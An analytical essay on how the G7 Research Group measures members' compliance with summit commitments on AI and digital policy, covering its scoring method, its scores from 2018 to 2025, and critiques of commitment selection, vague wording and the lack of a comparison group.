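Analysts first identify the commitments in the summit texts. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), which they follow, requires a commitment to be precise enough to measure, concern future action and bind the members themselves. "We will" and "we pledge" normally qualify, "we welcome" and "we urge" do not, and "we encourage" depends on the context. One sentence can contain several commitments. In one of the manual's examples, a pledge to import less energy by saving it and by developing alternative sources counts as two, because it names two separate measures.

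The analysts do not always apply the rules strictly. Kirton lists 21 quantum commitments for Kananaskis, but five come from a single sentence beginning "We acknowledge", in which the leaders say what the technology needs, such as secure supply chains, without promising to provide it.

The group then chooses about 20 commitments from each summit. They should include the most important ones, cover the main themes and roughly match each document's share of the total. After that, the selectors may prefer commitments that a government can meet within a year and on which information is easy to find. Volunteers, including students, search public sources for what each member did before the next summit. They give each of the seven countries and the EU one of three scores:

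- **+1** for full or nearly full compliance
- **0** for partial compliance or work in progress
- **−1** for no compliance, for action against the commitment, or if the analysts find no evidence either way

They average the eight scores and convert the result into a percentage with the formula (average + 1) ÷ 2 × 100.

For example, the Kananaskis leaders reiterated their commitment to peace in the Middle East. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gave six members +1, Japan 0 and the United States −1. The eight scores average 0.625. Adding 1, dividing by 2 and multiplying by 100 gives 81.25, which rounds to 81 percent.

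This does not mean that the members did 81 percent of what they promised. A score of 50 percent can mean that four of the eight did everything and four did nothing. The scale is fairly generous, since the group also gets 50 percent if all eight have started work and none has finished.

### What the three AI figures cover

Kirton published the 92 percent figure in December 2025. It is the average for four commitments, one each from 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023, and he compares it with a G7 average of 78 percent for all subjects and years. He left out the AI commitment from Apulia, which *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) had already scored. The final Kananaskis scores came out later. The table includes the scores from both Apulia and Kananaskis.

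| Summit | AI commitments | What the group assessed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix 2018 | 24 | Retraining workers | 75% |
| Biarritz 2019 | 1 | Exploring ways to share AI research | 100% |
| Cornwall 2021 | 1 | Rallying partners before a GPAI summit | 94% |
| Hiroshima 2023 | 6 | Starting the Hiroshima AI Process | 100% |
| Apulia 2024 | 25 | Inclusion and equal opportunities at work | 94% |
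| Kananaskis 2025 | 48 | AI adoption by small firms | 88% |
| Kananaskis 2025 | (same 48) | AI in energy systems | 88% |

The average of all seven is 91 percent, so the missing results make little difference. A perfect score can require very little. Every member got +1 for Biarritz, including the United States, which spent most of that year refusing to join GPAI.

The 74 percent figure covers all digital subjects, not only AI. Scott, in *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, bases it on 22 commitments going back to 2000. In June 2026 Kirton quoted it as if it covered only AI and quantum technology. The figure is also hard to reconcile with Scott's other numbers. She gives 72 percent for the worst year and more than 90 percent for three others, which should produce a higher average. Her scores for the eight members average about 77 percent.

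The 91 percent figure for Kananaskis covers six digital commitments: three on quantum technology, two on AI and one on digital divides. Members' average across all 20 of the summit's assessed commitments was lower, at 80 percent.

The next table compares the members. The first column of scores is Scott's, and the other two are derived from van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's individual scores.

| Member | Digital promises since 2000 | Six digital promises, Kananaskis | Two AI promises, Kananaskis |
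|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 90% | 92% | 75% |
| European Union | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Canada | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| France | 76% | 92% | 100% |
| Germany | 76% | 92% | 100% |
| United States | 76% | 83% | 75% |
| Japan | 71% | 75% | 50% |
| Italy | 51% | 92% | 100% |

Kirton gives the United States 84 percent at Kananaskis, apparently because he rounded twice. Japan's low score on AI is surprising because it started the Hiroshima process, but the score covers only two promises, so a change of one step on either would move it by 25 points. The American score does not reflect the order against Anthropic, because the order came eleven days after the assessment period ended on 1 June 2026 and none of the 20 commitments concerned access to frontier models.

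### How much the leaders promise

Digital subjects came up briefly in 2000 and have appeared at almost every summit since 2009. Scott counts 25,886 words on them in leaders' texts and 332 commitments, 271 of them made since 2016. The 2023 summit devoted the most words to digital subjects, 3,927, but its texts were so long that this was 13 percent of the total. At Kananaskis, 2,157 words made up 43 percent of the leaders' texts.

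According to Bitter, the digital share of all commitments reached 47 percent at Kananaskis and fell at Evian, though he does not give the Evian figure. He attributes the fall to the large number of commitments at Evian and to leaders' attention to wars and economic problems.

Kirton's counts do not support Bitter's claim that the digital share of commitments had grown at every summit since 2009. The share was about 9 percent in 2016, 8 percent in 2023 and 7 percent in 2024. It was unusually high at Kananaskis, partly because Canada's short statements contained 68 percent fewer commitments overall, according to Goheen and van Nieuwstadt (2026), while the number of digital ones roughly doubled to 70. Some fall at Evian was therefore likely even if the leaders had not lost interest in AI.

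The counts themselves depend on who is counting. For 2023, Scott finds 37 digital commitments and Kirton finds 54.

### An easy promise and a demanding one

In 2023 the G7 leaders told their ministers to hold talks on generative AI by the end of the year. Compliance is easy to check because it depends only on whether the officials met in time. By 30 October the leaders were "building on the progress made by relevant ministers" (G7, 2023). All eight members got full marks for keeping this commitment.

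The score shows that the governments kept their promise, which was only to talk. They went further and wrote the Hiroshima code, but a government that had attended the meetings and opposed any code would presumably have received the same score.

The Apulia promise was far more demanding, at least as written. The leaders said they would try to "ensure" that AI made working life more inclusive and gave people equal opportunities. Rudolph and MacKellar define "ensure" as making something certain to happen. No government could do that for a whole labour market in a year, so the analysts looked for actions rather than results.

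To score +1, a member needed four "strong actions", such as retraining programmes, AI lessons in schools, research on how AI will change jobs, or work with companies to create openings. Attending meetings, consulting unions and making supportive speeches counted as weak actions. A member with one to three strong actions, or several weak ones, got 0. A member that promoted AI at work but did nothing for inclusion got −1. Seven members received +1 and France received 0, for an overall score of 94 percent.

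A government could get full marks for funding four small courses in rural areas, even if large employers started using hiring software that rejects older applicants. The score is reasonable evidence that the government acted, but not that work became fairer. The Global Governance Program calls government action "first-order" compliance and treats its results as a separate matter, which the published scores do not measure.

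### How far to trust the scores

Critics can fairly object to how the G7 Research Group selects commitments to score. The *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hazra and Bisagni, 2024) covers 20 of that summit's 653 commitments. The group's analysts scored 20 of 469 from Apulia and 20 of 148 from Kananaskis. Their preference for promises that a government can meet within a year probably also favours easier ones.

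The group replies that it chooses commitments systematically to get a representative set, and it admits that they are not always the most important. On AI the set is not very representative, since the Kananaskis statement on AI contained roughly a third of the summit's commitments but supplied only three of the 20 chosen. Still, the group did not simply pick easy successes. Members would presumably have scored well on the work plan on energy and the Blueprint for small firms, which the G7 (2025) industry and digital ministers presented that December, but the group left both out.

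Vague wording is a more serious problem, because a government can keep a vague promise by doing almost anything on the subject. Kirton partly addresses this in a part of the manual added in March 2026, where he sorts commitments by their verbs. He counts "adopt", "implement" and "promote" as high ambition, and "sustain", "support" and "develop a roadmap" as low. By December 2025, members had scored 78 percent on the high-ambition promises from Kananaskis and about 70 percent on the low-ambition ones. The manual lists the second score as 35 percent because Kirton halved it as a penalty for low ambition.

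This result is only weak evidence that easy promises aren't inflating the average, because a promise's verb is a poor guide to its difficulty. Leaders promised to "promote" investment in quantum technology, and every member had full marks by December. They also promised a roadmap for critical minerals markets, with minimum standards, better tracing of minerals and a study of the effects on the market. This was one of the summit's most specific promises, yet it counts as low ambition under Kirton's rule. It scored 25 percent in the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen 2026).

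Without the roadmap, Kirton's two groups would have scored about the same in December. In the final scores, the high-ambition group leads by about ten points, more than half of which comes from the roadmap. The two AI promises do not support his argument either, because both scored 88 percent even though members promised to "adopt" AI in energy systems but only to "sustain" investment for small firms.

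Some governments also get credit for things they were going to do anyway. Under the manual, action before a summit generally does not count, but a country that has already signed a treaty gets +1 for a promise to sign it, as long as it does not withdraw. Money from a budget announced shortly before the summit can also count if a substantial part of it is paid out during the year.

The AI promise on small firms is an example. ISED describes the measures it lists under the Roadmap as "existing and planned" investments. In *From commitments to coordination* (G7 France: The Évian Summit, 2026), Federica Marconi, a researcher at an Italian think tank, cites three examples of progress: the EU's InvestAI initiative, a German "living lab" for small firms and a €24 million French fund to reduce the risk of AI investments. InvestAI began before the promise was made, so continuing it is consistent with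 a promise to "sustain" investment but does not show that the summit changed EU policy.

In its defence, the group argues that keeping a programme is also a decision, since governments can always cut one, and that promises tend to fade unless leaders renew them. Both points are reasonable. But under the manual's stated rules, compliance does not require strict causality, so even a perfect score cannot show that a government acted because of the summit.

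The hardest objection to answer is that there is no comparison group. South Korea and Australia are rich democracies outside the G7 that also train workers and support AI companies. If analysts gave them 94 percent on the Apulia promise too, the G7 members' result would probably reflect what rich countries were doing in 2024 and 2025 regardless of any summit.

The University of Toronto's researchers could run this test fairly easily. They already use the same three-point scale, described in *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, to score G20 members, including South Korea and Australia. But those scores are for G20 promises, so the results are not directly comparable. The manual's list of caveats does not cover non-members, though the manual acknowledges that nobody knows whether governments keep G7 promises better than those they make at home or in other forums.

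Some scores may also be too low. A government that acts without publicising it may get −1 because volunteers cannot find the evidence. The group invites corrections and can change a score later.

### Deadlines, ministers and money

The group's researchers also look for "catalysts", features of a commitment that are associated with higher compliance. These include a deadline, a sum of money, a task for ministers and the name of an organisation that will help. The researchers record which features each commitment has, then compare the average compliance scores of commitments with and without each one.

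Ella Kokotsis, the group's research director, recommends clear deadlines for promises on energy, but the group's averages don't show whether deadlines help. Climate commitments with a deadline averaged 76 percent compliance (Pirzada 2026), slightly less than the G7's 78 percent for all subjects. Climate commitments that mention the UN climate convention averaged 79 percent. Development commitments with a one-year timetable averaged 90 percent (Dobson 2026), but the gap between climate and development may have more to do with the subjects than with the deadlines.

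Even if governments clearly kept promises with deadlines more often than others, that would not show that the deadlines made the difference. Officials are more likely to agree to a date they expect to meet, so the promises with deadlines may have been easier to keep. Comparing promises of similar difficulty could help, but only seven AI commitments have been scored, which is far too few.

Kokotsis and Scott both recommend meetings of ministers to follow up on summits. The G7's record on AI gives this recommendation some support. Leaders set ministers end-of-year deadlines for the Hiroshima talks in 2023 and the energy work plan in 2025, and the ministers met both. But they only had to hold discussions and write a plan, which were within their control. Neither case shows that a ministerial meeting would get a power station built or a dangerous model tested.

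Funding is harder to assess because none of the seven scored AI commitments specifies an amount. An amount would make a promise easier to check. The manual gives the example of a promise made in 2020 to raise $100 billion by 2025. Analysts would expect $20 billion in the first year and could compare each member's contribution with its share. They cannot do this with the promise to "sustain investments" in AI for small firms, because the leaders did not say how much they were already investing.
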